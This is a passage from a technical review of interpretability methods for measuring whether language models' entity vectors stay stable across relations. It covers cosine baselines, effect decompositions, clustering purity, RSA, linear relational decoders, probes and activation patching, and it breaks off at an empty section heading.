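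The cause is largely an offset that all the vectors share. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the vectors of each vocabulary item over its contexts and measures how far these averages lie from their common center. In GPT-2, the typical distance is about 0.8 times the center's distance from zero in early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last layer. In the worked example, it is 0.32 times. Subtracting the mean removes the offset. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), the average cosine between cluster centers of Pythia-160m vectors falls from 0.362 to 0.002 after the mean is subtracted.

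*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that Mu and Viswanath proposed in 2018 to subtract the mean from word vectors and remove the few directions in which the vectors vary most. Among the six recent models it compares, GPT-OSS-120B has about 60 times the anisotropy of the next most anisotropic, so a cosine threshold that suits one model may be meaningless in another.

Thresholds don't carry over between layers either. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that anisotropy in decoder models peaks in the middle layers and that a word's vectors become more specific to their context in upper layers. A rise in raw cosine toward the middle layers may therefore have nothing to do with entities. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures two baselines at every layer,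 and both are easy to report next to a raw cosine. The first is the average cosine of randomly paired vectors. The second is the length of the mean vector divided by the mean length of the vectors, which is near 1 when a shared direction dominates and is 0.95 in the worked example.

The choice of mean also affects the cosines. When an experimenter subtracts the mean of a small set from the members of that set, some of the cosines must be negative. With $n$ centered vectors of equal length, the average cosine over all pairs is exactly $-1/(n-1)$, or −1/3 for the four vectors above. This partly explains the −0.8 between France and Japan. With a mean taken from thousands of other prompts, unrelated entities would usually have cosines near zero.

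Subtracting a separate mean for each relation removes any effect the relation has on all entities alike, so it can't be used to measure the relation's total effect. In the example, it would delete the third coordinate and give France a cosine of 1 across relations.

### The entity effect as a yardstick

Suppose the third coordinate in the example were 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1. The raw cosine between France's two vectors would still be 0.85, which sounds high, but the cosine between France and Japan under the same relation would also be 0.85. Changing the relation would then move the vector exactly as far as changing the country, which can't be inferred from the cosine between France's two vectors alone.

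This is why the eight-prompt design includes pairs with the same relation and different entities. In the original example, the squared distances are 4 for a change of relation and 36 for a change of country, a ratio of 1 to 9. Subtracting the mean or multiplying all the vectors by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so it is easier to compare across layers and models than a cosine.

The ratio depends on which entities are used for comparison. France is probably easier to distinguish from a violin than from Belgium, so a mix of entity types will make the relation effect look small. Comparing entities of the same type is a fairer test. Reporting the distance to the nearest other entity also helps, because France's vector could move far less than the average distance between countries and still end up closer to Belgium's than to where it started.

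With two entities and two relations, the comparison can be made more precise. Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, writes the four vectors of such a design as

$$h_{ab} = \mu + aA + bB + abI$$

where $a$ and $b$ are each 1 or −1. Applied to the present question, $a$ selects the entity and $b$ the relation. The vector $\mu$ is the mean, $A$ is the effect of the entity, $B$ is the effect of the relation, and $I$ is their interaction, meaning whatever is specific to one combination of entity and relation. The interaction's share of the variation is

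$$\eta_I = \frac{\|I\|^2}{\|A\|^2 + \|B\|^2 + \|I\|^2}$$

In the worked example, the entity accounts for 90% of the variation, the relation for 10% and the interaction for none. The vector $d$ from the eight-prompt design in the previous section equals $4I$.

This decomposition also shows a weakness of the simple ratio. The average squared distance is $4(\|A\|^2 + \|I\|^2)$ when the entity changes and $4(\|B\|^2 + \|I\|^2)$ when the relation changes. A large interaction increases both distances and moves the ratio toward 1, even if the relation has no general effect. Studies should therefore report the three shares alongside the ratio.

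Effects in a model's hidden states do not always add up, and the interactions between them can be large. Shu gave three small models facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", varied the two colors independently and read the vectors near the end of the question. The interaction between the colors made up 9% to 22% of the variation in an early layer and 49% to 82% in a middle one. When Shu varied grammatical number instead, the interaction stayed below 10%. These experiments vary attributes that the prompt itself supplies, so the percentages don't carry over to capitals and languages.

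Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, apply the same kind of decomposition to larger designs, in which many words each appear in several grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. They find an interaction in all six pretrained models they test, and it grows across the layers. The same analysis could be applied to many countries and many questions, with entities in place of words and relations in place of classes.

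Averages over a limited number of contexts contain noise, which inflates every component. To correct for this, Houghton and colleagues split the contexts into two halves, estimate each component in each half, and take the dot product of the two estimates, so that independent noise cancels on average. In a test across relations, the halves could contain different paraphrases of each relation.

They also trained small networks on artificial languages in which they controlled the interaction. Networks that used ReLU, a common nonlinear function, developed an interaction even when the language contained none. Its median share was only 0.6% in the widest networks, but it differed significantly from zero in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Even a statistically significant interaction is therefore weak evidence of recall.

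### Two studies of key vectors

Two studies measure how much an entity's key vector moves when something other than the entity changes, and their results seem at first to disagree. Both study the activations that editing methods rely on, but neither varies the relation.

The first experiment is in the appendix of SUIT, the editing method of Park and colleagues. They drew 1,000 random sets of two entities and two contexts, and combined each set into four sentences. The contexts were templates such as "In the news article, {E} was mentioned repeatedly" and "During the committee meeting, {E} was mentioned repeatedly", where {E} is the entity's name. For each set, they computed the squared distance between one entity's keys in the two contexts, and the average squared distance between the two entities' keys in the same context.

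They made these measurements separately in two parts of the key space. The entity-agnostic part, which SUIT removes before editing, consists of the directions in which the keys of many entities are jointly largest. The entity-specific part is everything perpendicular to those directions. Removing the entity-agnostic part resembles subtracting the mean, since the largest direction in uncentered data usually lies close to the mean.

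| Part of the key | Squared distance when the entity changes | Squared distance when the prefix changes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-specific | 18.09 | 2.79 | 6.5 |
| Entity-agnostic | 4.52 | 0.42 | 10.8 |
| Whole key (sum of both) | 22.61 | 3.21 | 7.0 |

The key depends much more on the entity than on the prefix, but the prefix's effect is not negligible. The ratio of 7.0 is between squared distances, so changing the prefix moves the key about 38% as far as changing the entity.

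Park and colleagues also report the normalized squared distance between keys when the entity changes minus the distance when the prefix changes. This difference is 0.80 in the entity-specific part and 0.36 in the entity-agnostic part. If the keys have similar lengths, the distances can be converted into approximate cosines. In the entity-specific part, the cosine is about 0.85 for the same entity across prefixes and about 0.05 for two different entities. In the entity-agnostic part, the corresponding values are about 0.96 and 0.60.

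The second study gives a less stable picture. Yan and colleagues took 100 facts from CounterFact and recorded key vectors in layer 5 of LLaMA-2 under three kinds of disturbance:

- They placed 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text before the prompt. The whitened similarity to the original key fell from 1 to between 0.2 and 0.9.
- They replaced the name with another name for the same entity, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia". The similarity mostly fell below 0.4.
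- They shuffled the tokens of the name, for example by placing "ia" before "Sloven". The similarity again mostly fell below 0.4, in some cases to the level of randomly chosen keys.

Yan and colleagues conclude that a model's own activations are too unstable to be reliable keys. An edit tied to one key can fail when that key moves.

The results are easier to reconcile than the conclusions suggest, because the studies used different measures and different prefixes. In the worked example, whitening reduced a raw cosine of 0.98 to a score of 0.33, and it could similarly make the small movements that Park and colleagues observed look large. A prefix of 512 tokens on another subject also gives attention much more text to draw on than a few words of introduction do, and it moves the name to a much later position.

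The second and third disturbances change the name. Shuffling "Sloven" and "ia" puts a different token at the entity position, so the vector differs even before the first layer. A low similarity in this case shows that keys depend on the wording of a name, but the key for "Slovenia" could still stay nearly constant across sentences that spell the name normally. Only the long unrelated text tests the same kind of change as the experiment by Park and colleagues.

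The two studies also use different baselines. Park and colleagues compare the effect of a prefix with the effect of replacing the entity with another one, while Yan and colleagues compare a disturbed key with the undisturbed key and with random keys. A key can lose half of its whitened similarity and still remain much closer to its own entity than to any other. The first comparison is therefore more useful for deciding whether the key still identifies Slovenia, and the second for predicting how much of an edit will take effect.

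To examine other entities, Yan and colleagues separately searched about 80 million tokens of text for unrelated passages whose keys resemble those of CounterFact entities. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ends in "Kobe". The search shows that some keys of different entities overlap strongly, but it doesn't show that two athletes typically have similar keys, because it selected the most extreme matches from a huge sample.

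Neither study measures what happens to an entity's vector when "capital" becomes "language". This relation effect could be considerably larger than the prefix effect that Park and colleagues measured, because "The capital of", unlike the neutral prefix "In the news article", indicates which fact the model will need. Repeating the four-sentence test with "The capital of {E}" and "The language of {E}", and reporting both the squared distances and the whitened similarities, would measure the relation effect directly.

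### Whether the vectors still separate the entities

Distances between pairs do not directly show whether a vector still marks its own entity, the property called identity stability. Purity and inverse purity, which Sakata and colleagues use, test this with many entities at once:

1. Average all vectors of each entity to obtain its center.
2. Assign every vector to the nearest center. The vectors nearest to France's center form the France cluster, whatever entity they actually came from.
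3. Purity is the share of vectors that belong to the most common entity in their cluster.
4. Inverse purity is the share of vectors that land in their own entity's cluster.

The F1 score combines purity $P$ and inverse purity $I$ as $2PI/(P+I)$. Suppose France and Belgium have ten vectors each, and two of France's vectors are closest to Belgium's center. The France cluster then has eight vectors, all from France, and the Belgium cluster has twelve, ten of them from Belgium. Purity and inverse purity are both 18/20, or 0.9.

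These scores can be perfect even when an entity's vectors move very far. If the relation coordinates in the worked example were 100 and −100, France's two vectors would point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.98. Their center would be (10, 3, 0), which is slightly closer to both of them than Japan's center at (10, −3, 0), so purity would still be 1. A high score therefore supports identity stability but gives very little information about vector stability.

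Sakata and colleagues applied the method to about 160,000 sentences that mention nearly 7,900 entities. They tested names that can refer to several entities, such as "Oxford", and entities that go by several names. For each model, they combined F1 results across levels of difficulty into one score. At the best layer, the five models scored about 0.8 to 0.9 on ambiguous names and 0.66 to 0.8 on entities with varied names, well above fixed word vectors. The spelling of the names still mattered. For Saski Baskonia, a basketball team also known as "Taugrés", Llama-2-7B had an F1 of 0.5.

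In Llama-2-7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8, near its peak. The vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the start but clearly separate by layer 8. Here the surrounding text moves the vectors in a way that makes the entity easier to identify, so movement alone is not a sign of instability.

Random vectors also do well on this test if they have enough dimensions. With thousands of dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular to each other. If each entity has $n$ random vectors of length $r$, the squared distance from a vector to its own entity's center is about $r^2(1 - 1/n)$, because the vector itself contributes to that center. The squared distance to any other entity's center is about $r^2(1 + 1/n)$. Every vector is therefore assigned to the right cluster, although none contains any information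 about entities. Sakata and colleagues found that random vectors scored near zero with few dimensions and almost perfectly with many.

They therefore reduced all the models' vectors to 20 dimensions. Llama-2-7B still reached an F1 of 0.90, only 3% lower than with all 4,096 dimensions. But they chose the 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find directions that separate the entities well and tends to discard directions in which an entity's vectors vary with the context. The high scores show that a small part of the hidden state identifies the entity consistently, while the rest may vary a great deal.

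The problem with random vectors would be worst in a small test across relations. With only two vectors per entity, each vector makes up half of its own center, so random vectors would score perfectly in a high-dimensional space. Computing the centers from some relations and testing on another would avoid this. For example, France's center could be computed from the capital, currency and population prompts, and the test would check whether the vector from the language prompt is closer to it than to any other entity's center. Sakata and colleagues did not do this. They used ordinary text, without controlling the relation, and read each name from a repeated copy of its sentence.

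A simpler alternative uses neighbors instead of centers. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) measures what share of a token's nearest neighbors are occurrences of the same word. The share is close to 1 in early and middle layers. By the last layers, it falls to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the texts with the most varied vocabulary, which is still far above chance. This test needs no labels to select dimensions, and a vector cannot count as its own neighbor. However, it can't distinguish Georgia the country from Georgia the state, because it only checks whether the words match.

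### Whether the entities keep their relative positions

All the vectors might move when the relation changes and still keep the same arrangement. Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, tests for this. For 50 countries, it would work as follows:

1. Record each country's vector in the capital prompt and compute the similarity of all 1,225 pairs of countries.
2. Do the same with the language prompt.
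3. Compute the rank correlation between the two lists of 1,225 similarities.

A result of 1 means that the pairs have the same order from most to least similar under both relations. Adding the same vector to every country doesn't change the distances between them, so if the similarities come from ordinary distances, RSA ignores the general effect of the relation ($B$ in the decomposition above) and responds to the interaction. For example, the correlation would fall if the language prompt drew Brazil and Portugal together because both answers are "Portuguese", while the capital prompt kept them apart.

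Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used RSA to test whether concepts keep their relative positions across contexts. They showed LLaMA3-70B between 1 and 120 solved examples, then a description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and the model had to name the thing described. They compared the arrangements that different numbers of examples produced, using concepts drawn from a set of 1,854 everyday objects. The correlation with the arrangement after 120 examples was 0.800 with one example and 0.970 with 24.

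Xu and colleagues call this a context-independent structure, but the contexts differ only in their solved examples, and all of them ask for the name of an object. The vectors also come from the arrow, in the second-to-last layer, where the model is about to produce its answer. The right answer is "moon" in every context, so some of the agreement may reflect the shared answer. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) finds in its own experiments that arrangement by answer is generally strongest close to the output. Changing the relation for France also changes the answer, so the result of 0.970 gives little indication of how far the vector would move in that case, and even less of how far it would move at the entity position.

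*Structure Before Collapse* also uses a version of RSA that could separate these explanations. It compares the measured similarities with an idealized table, where two inputs score 1 if they share an answer and 0 otherwise. For a test across relations, an experimenter could build three such tables, one each for shared entity, shared relation and shared answer. Prompts about France and Germany help to distinguish the relation table from the answer table, because "The currency of France is" and "The currency of Germany is" share both a relation and an answer, while the capital prompts for the two countries share only the relation.

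The relative positions of vectors can stay the same even when their absolute positions change. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) studies a low-dimensional subspace in which models encode which entity and which relation a statement in the prompt concerns. The subspace's location varies between contexts, but the mappings between locations are consistent. A decoder trained in one context could therefore fail in another even though the relative positions were unchanged. If France's vectors behaved this way across relations, cosine similarity would correctly show that the vectors had moved, and RSA would correctly show that relative positions were stable.

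## Reading different facts from one entity vector

A model that correctly completes both "France's capital is" and "France's language is" gets both answers from the same vectors at "France", so an entity vector can be useful without changing with the question. The vector could contain many facts, with later computation selecting the one that matches the relation, or it could contain little more than the country's identity, with later layers supplying the fact.

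### Three steps from entity to answer

Geva and colleagues argued in 2023 that an entity's vector contains many facts. They studied two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly. In their account, early MLP layers enrich the entity vector, information about the relation then reaches the final position, and attention heads there extract the matching attribute.

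To test whether attributes accumulate at the entity position, they converted hidden states into scores for every vocabulary token, as the model does after its last layer, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens from each. The attributes rate is the share of these tokens that also appear in Wikipedia passages about the entity, excluding common words and word fragments. At the entity position it rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far above the rate at other positions. For Iron Man, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". The average of the name's starting vectors had a rate of only 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J, so the model adds most of these associations as it processes the name, mainly through its MLP layers. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at the entity position lowered the rate by about 88% on average, while switching off attention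 lowered it by less than 30%.

The measure is rough because it counts associated words rather than correct facts. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta". Converting a middle-layer vector into words with the method used for the last layer is also only an approximation, as Geva and colleagues acknowledge.

To trace how information reaches the final position, researchers blocked attention from that position to chosen tokens over several neighboring layers. Blocking attention to the entity's tokens in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens reduced it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the final position before information about the entity does, in both prompt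 orders.

In 68% of the prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the final position had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31% for MLP layers. When attention extracted an answer in this way, the same token ranked only about 1,000th on average in the entity's own vector, so the heads do more than copy the entity's most prominent association.

Geva and colleagues also tested whether the heads need the enriched vector. They gave the attention layers the hidden states of the entity's tokens from an early layer instead of the later ones. The share of prompts in which attention extracted the answer fell by up to 50%. The same substitution at the other tokens had a weaker effect. Because the early states came from the same prompt as the ones they replaced, the result shows that enrichment matters but leaves open whether a vector enriched in a prompt about one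 relation would also work for another.

### Adding evidence instead of selecting a fact

In the three-step account, the heads select one attribute and ignore the rest. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, describe a less selective process. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8B and a small handwritten set of prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each attention head, they calculated how much its output raises the score of every possible next token, and how much of that increase comes from the entity's tokens or the relation's. Four components contribute to the answer:

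- Subject heads draw mainly on the entity and promote its attributes whatever the question. For example, one still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- Relation heads draw mainly on the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, almost regardless of the entity.
- Mixed heads draw on both.
- MLP layers at the final position promote many possible answers to the relation.

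The right answer wins because it receives support from both the entity and the relation. Here is an example with invented scores:

| Next token | From "Colosseum" | From "in the country of" | Total | From "in the city of" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Rome | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Madrid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The entity contributes the same scores to both questions, yet the answer changes from Italy to Rome. The model exponentiates the scores to get probabilities, so a lead of 2 points is enough to make the top answer about seven times as likely as its closest rivals. No component has to select the one correct fact from the entity's vector.

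This mechanism requires little more than for the entity vector to supply the same associations whatever the relation. It also explains why a model's top candidates often include true but irrelevant facts about the entity. Subject and relation heads aren't perfectly separate, though. The relation can affect how strongly a subject head attends to the entity, and Chughtai and colleagues report preliminary evidence that relation heads depend more on the entity in larger models. Their prompts also name the entity before the relation, so the entity vector could not vary with the relation.

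### How many facts one vector can hold

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a simplified setting, a single vector can hold the answers to many questions despite its limited room. Each of $R$ relations randomly pairs each of $N$ entities with a different attribute. The model receives an entity and then a relation, and must output the attribute.

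They prove that a one-layer transformer can answer all $NR$ questions with vectors of

$$d = 6R\log N + 1$$

numbers and an MLP whose width is proportional to $R \log N$. In their construction, the entity's embedding, which is the vector the model looks up before the first layer, consists of $R$ blocks. Each block encodes the answer for one relation. For France, one block would encode Paris, another French and another the euro. The MLP passes on the block for the relation in the question and suppresses the others.

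A simple gate shows how an MLP can do this. The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose that $x$ is a number in the capital block, between 0 and 1, and that a signal $g$ is 1 if the question is about capitals and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{ReLU}(x + g - 1)$$

equals $x$ for a question about capitals and 0 for any other question. The vector for France stays the same, and only the signal changes.

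The required vector size grows in proportion to the number of relations $R$, but only logarithmically with the number of entities $N$. The facts still take up space, but in the embedding table instead of the MLP. If the embeddings are fixed and random, the attention and MLP weights have to store the facts, and the number of weights must grow roughly in proportion to $NR$.

Ordinary training produced similar solutions. With 4,096 entities and up to 16 relations, networks with trainable embeddings memorized every fact once the vectors had 128 numbers. Networks with frozen random embeddings needed 512 numbers for 16 relations. Ravfogel and colleagues then froze a trained network's MLP, drew a new set of random facts and built new embeddings that encoded them in the same way. The MLP answered many of the new questions without further training, so it had learned a general method for selecting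 facts from an entity vector.

When the vectors were too small, the networks often erred by giving another attribute of the right entity. With 16 relations and vectors of 24 to 48 numbers, 78% to 84% of the wrong answers were of this kind, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. An equivalent error would be to answer "French" when asked for the capital of France. A model that makes this error may still have identified the right entity.

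Questions that chain relations, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", are much harder to answer from one vector. With 10 relations, an entity has 10 direct answers but 100 two-step answers. With $R$ relations, an entity's embedding must grow in proportion to $R^k$ to store the answers to all $k$-step questions. A model can avoid this by using a much larger MLP as a lookup table, or by writing out the intermediate answer and then looking up the next fact.

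The theorem shows that one unchanged vector can be enough, not that real models work this way. Its entity vector is constant by design because it is an embedding and the entity comes first. For real models, the evidence from Ravfogel and colleagues is correlational. They trained linear probes on five pretrained models to predict the first token of an answer from the hidden state at the entity position. A linear probe is a simple predictor that computes weighted sums of a vector's numbers. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layer, the average score ranged from 0.44 for facts about films to 0.69 for facts about people. The score for people was already 0.44 before the first layer, so part of the information was in the embeddings and the layers added the rest.

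### Fitting a linear decoder for one relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, derive a decoder from the model itself. For a fixed relation, let $s$ be the hidden state at the entity position in some middle layer, and $o$ the last-layer hidden state at the final position, from which the model predicts the answer. Everything the model does between the two is a complicated function $o = F(s)$. They approximate it with

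$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

where LRE stands for linear relational embedding. The procedure for a relation such as "plays the sport of" is:

1. Choose eight athletes whose sport the model knows. Write a prompt for each, with the other seven as solved examples in front.
2. Run each prompt and record $s_i$ and $o_i$.
3. Compute the Jacobian $W_i = \partial o/\partial s$ at $s_i$. This matrix shows how much each number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly.
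4. Compute the offset $b_i = o_i - W_i s_i$.
5. Average the eight matrices to get $W$ and the eight offsets to get $b$.
6. Multiply $W$ by a constant $\beta$, which Hernandez and colleagues set once for each model.

The constant $\beta$ is needed because the slopes at single points underestimate the change from one entity to another. Its best value in GPT-J was 2.25.

A decoder is faithful if it gives the same answers as the full model for new entities. With $D$ for the model's conversion of a last-layer vector into token scores, and $M$ test entities,

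$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_t D(\text{LRE}(s_i))_t = \arg\max_t D(o_i)_t\right]$$

The bracket counts 1 when the two top tokens match and 0 otherwise. Averaged over 47 relations in GPT-J, faithfulness was 0.59, or 0.43 without the constant. The average hides large differences:

| Relation | Faithfulness in GPT-J |
|---|---|
| Superlative of an adjective | 0.92 to 0.93 |
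| Capital of a country | 0.84 to 0.87 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.78 to 0.81 |
| Occupation of a person | 0.41 to 0.46 |
| CEO of a company | 0.06 at most |

The ranges in the first four rows come from different phrasings of the same relation, which made little difference. The last row is the best result of any linear method Hernandez and colleagues tried, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. Decoders failed most often when the answers were names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many such names for a model to encode linearly in a single layer. It remains unclear whether the company's vector contains the CEO's name in a more complicated form or whether later layers retrieve it.

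The decoder's performance also depends on the layer. For athletes' sports, it worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. When Hernandez and colleagues removed the relation words, so that "basketball" came directly after "LeBron James", faithfulness kept improving in later layers. They attribute the failure to late layers replacing information about the entity with preparation for the next word. In an ordinary sentence, the next word after the name is "plays", which does not indicate the sport.

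### Decoders that work for several relations

A decoder that reads a landmark's country from its vector and another that reads a city's country may not be evidence of two separate relations. To test this, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's decoder to the entities of every other relation in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*. They trained the decoders on true answers instead of computing them from the Jacobian, and also scored them against true answers.

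On the 47 relations of Hernandez and colleagues, most decoders worked best for their own relation, but some also scored above 0.7 on another. This overlap was clearer in an extended set of 79 relations. The decoders for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were nearly interchangeable, scoring about 0.65 in every combination. The occupation decoder even outperformed the characteristic decoder on characteristics. Relations whose answers concern countries formed another such group, and antonyms of adjectives and nouns formed a third.

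Christ and colleagues conclude that these decoders mostly extract broad properties, such as "country of X" or "gender of X", rather than specific relations. They built the extended set to contain overlapping relations, so it can't show how common such overlap is among relations in general. Some overlaps were superficial. For example, the decoder for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because "fastest" often begins with the same token as "fast".

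The number of decoders that succeed on an entity vector can exceed the number of separate facts it encodes. Suppose the vector for the Eiffel Tower encoded only its country. Decoders for the tower's country, the local language and the local currency could all succeed, because France determines all three answers. Tests of stability have the same problem. If a decoder for the local language works on a vector from a prompt about the currency, the vector may have kept only the country.

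Researchers can guard against this by applying every decoder to every relation and by choosing relations whose answers don't determine one another, such as a musician's instrument and birthplace. They should also compare the decoders' scores with the score from a simple guess, such as always giving each relation's most common answer. Christ and colleagues compressed the decoders for all 79 relations into one small shared model, which scored 0.42 on average for new entities. Guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.30.

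### Vectors computed without the question

The solved examples make Hernandez and colleagues' prompts relation-first, so the entity vector could contain the sport only because the preceding text is about sports. To check this, they applied the decoders fitted on these prompts to vectors from prompts that contained only the entity's name, and faithfulness was similar. The vector therefore contains the information even when the prompt doesn't ask for it, in a form that the same linear map can read. This is some of the best evidence that part of an entity's vector is stable across questions. However, the test only compares prompts that ask about a relation with prompts that ask nothing, so it doesn't show that a vector from a prompt about birthplaces would work equally well in a decoder for sports.

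Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people, works and events from the hidden states of Llama-2 models at the end of each name. Asking for a place's latitude and longitude before naming it made little difference to the probes' accuracy, while putting random tokens before the name lowered it noticeably. The models therefore seem to encode a place's location whether or not the prompt asks for it. However, probes can be equally accurate on two sets of vectors that differ, so this result doesn't show how close the vectors from different prompts are to each other.

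Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, try to predict a model's whole probability distribution over the possible answers from a vector computed without the question. Their inputs are sentences, not bare entity names. For a question about tense, the method works as follows:

1. Give the model an instruction to identify the tense, then a sentence such as "Yesterday, we watched a movie". Record the probabilities of "past", "present" and "future".
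2. Give the model the sentence alone and record the hidden state at its end.
3. Train a linear probe to predict the probabilities from step 1 using only the hidden state from step 2.
4. Test the probe on new sentences.

They measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$d_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

where $p$ is the model's distribution and $q$ is the probe's. It is 0 when the two are identical. On tense, with last-layer vectors, the average was about 0.02 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 for Gemma-2-2B. For a sense of scale, suppose the model gives "past" a probability of 90% and the other two answers 5% each. A probe that gives "past" 83% and divides the rest equally has a divergence of 0.02. One that gives it 60% has a divergence of 0.23.

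Gemma's probabilities were more extreme, which changes what a given divergence means, so the gap between the models doesn't necessarily show that Gemma's vectors contain less information about tense. Probes using vectors from a middle layer matched each model's most likely answer with F1 scores above 0.9.

A low divergence can also be trivial. If a model gives nearly the same answer to every sentence, a probe can ignore the hidden state and still predict the answer. Valer and colleagues therefore report a score for how uniform a model's answers are, where 1 means they are all the same. When asked whether sentences were subjective, Gemma scored 0.91, so its probe results for that question are nearly meaningless.

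The result on tense shows that a model can compute the information needed for an answer before it receives the question, and that a linear map can turn this information into a close approximation of the model's answer. Even this result doesn't carry over directly to France and its capital, because the tense of a sentence is visible in its words, while the model has to retrieve the capital from memory.

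### Relation probes on attention heads

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, try to identify the relation a model is using while it recalls an attribute, rather than decode the attribute itself. They give the model a text with the entity names blanked out and have it write the completed text. Just before it writes the second name, they record what each attention head adds to the hidden state.

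Linear probes trained on these contributions identified the correct relation out of five in 90% to 91% of cases, with only five training examples per relation. With 16 relations, the F1 score was 67% to 72%. Scores varied widely between relations. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were 99% for the constellation of a star but 40% for "part of", which can connect almost any two things. These results fit the claim that information about the relation reaches the position where the model predicts the answer.

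When the probes could use only what the heads drew from the last token of the first entity's name, their accuracy at distinguishing five relations fell to about 65%, still far above the 20% expected by chance. This could mean that the preceding text had put information about the relation into the entity's vector. But the relation could also have changed how strongly each head attended to the entity, even if the vector stayed the same. The entity's type also hints at the relation, since stars belong to constellations and people have spouses. Using the same entities for every relation would rule out this last explanation.

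### Why decoding a fact does not show that the model uses it

A probe is a separate predictor, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a powerful one can learn the task itself instead of revealing structure already in the vector. For example, a probe trained on every country could learn to map France's vector to "Paris" using an association stored in its own parameters. Testing on countries that were not in the training data prevents this. Linear probes also have less capacity to learn the task themselves. Researchers can check for the problem by training the same probe on arbitrary labels.

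Even if the fact is in the vector, later layers may not use it. Hernandez and colleagues showed this with prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the sentence a third time. GPT-J usually repeated the falsehood, and its top answer was correct in only 2% of nearly 12,000 prompts. But when they applied the relation's decoder to the entity's last mention, the decoder's top answer was correct in 54% of them.

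Changing a vector and checking how a probe responds doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained probes to recognize relations between words, such as "happy" and "sad" as antonyms. They then added or removed selected features in the models' activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reliably changed the probe's decision. They did not measure the effect on the model's next token, so the changed features may have had no effect on the model's output. They limit their causal claims to the probe.

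A failed probe is equally inconclusive. GPT-J named 69 CEOs correctly even though no linear decoder could recover them from the companies' vectors. Activation patching avoids these problems because it measures the model's own answer.

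## Transplanting entity vectors between prompts

Activation patching tests functional stability directly, but the result depends on the choice of prompts, layer, position and controls.

### The procedure

The prompt that supplies the vector is the donor, and the prompt into which the experimenter inserts it is the receiver. A transplant at the entity position has five steps:

1. Choose two prompts that the model answers correctly.
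2. Run the donor and record the hidden state at the entity position after a chosen layer.
3. Run the receiver up to the same layer and overwrite the hidden state at its entity position with the recorded one.
4. Let the model compute the remaining layers, and record its answer.
5. Repeat this for other layers and for many pairs of prompts.

The layer determines how demanding the test is. Before the first layer, the vector for "France" is an entry in the model's embedding table, so transplanting it has the same effect as typing "France" into the receiver. This would work even if every later vector were useless outside its own prompt. In deeper layers, the vector can reflect more of the donor's context. But a transplant after layer 15 doesn't change the receiver's first 15 layers, so the vectors for tokens after the name may still contain information about the original entity.

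The simplest criterion for success is that the first token of the expected answer becomes the model's top prediction. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, mostly uses interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs in which the patched model gives the output a hypothesis predicts. A graded alternative is the logit difference, which is one answer's score minus another's before the model converts scores into probabilities. It shows a shift toward "French" even if "Japanese" still comes first. *MIB* uses it for some tasks, following Zhang and Nanda's advice in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023).

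A transplant also needs controls. Besides patching a vector back into its own run, an experimenter can insert a random vector, which should not produce the expected answer. A donor with the same relation as the receiver provides a baseline. Suppose France's vector produces the expected answer to a language question 95% of the time when taken from another language question, but only 60% of the time when taken from a capital question. Changing the donor's relation then lowers the success rate by 35 points.

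### Five possible answers

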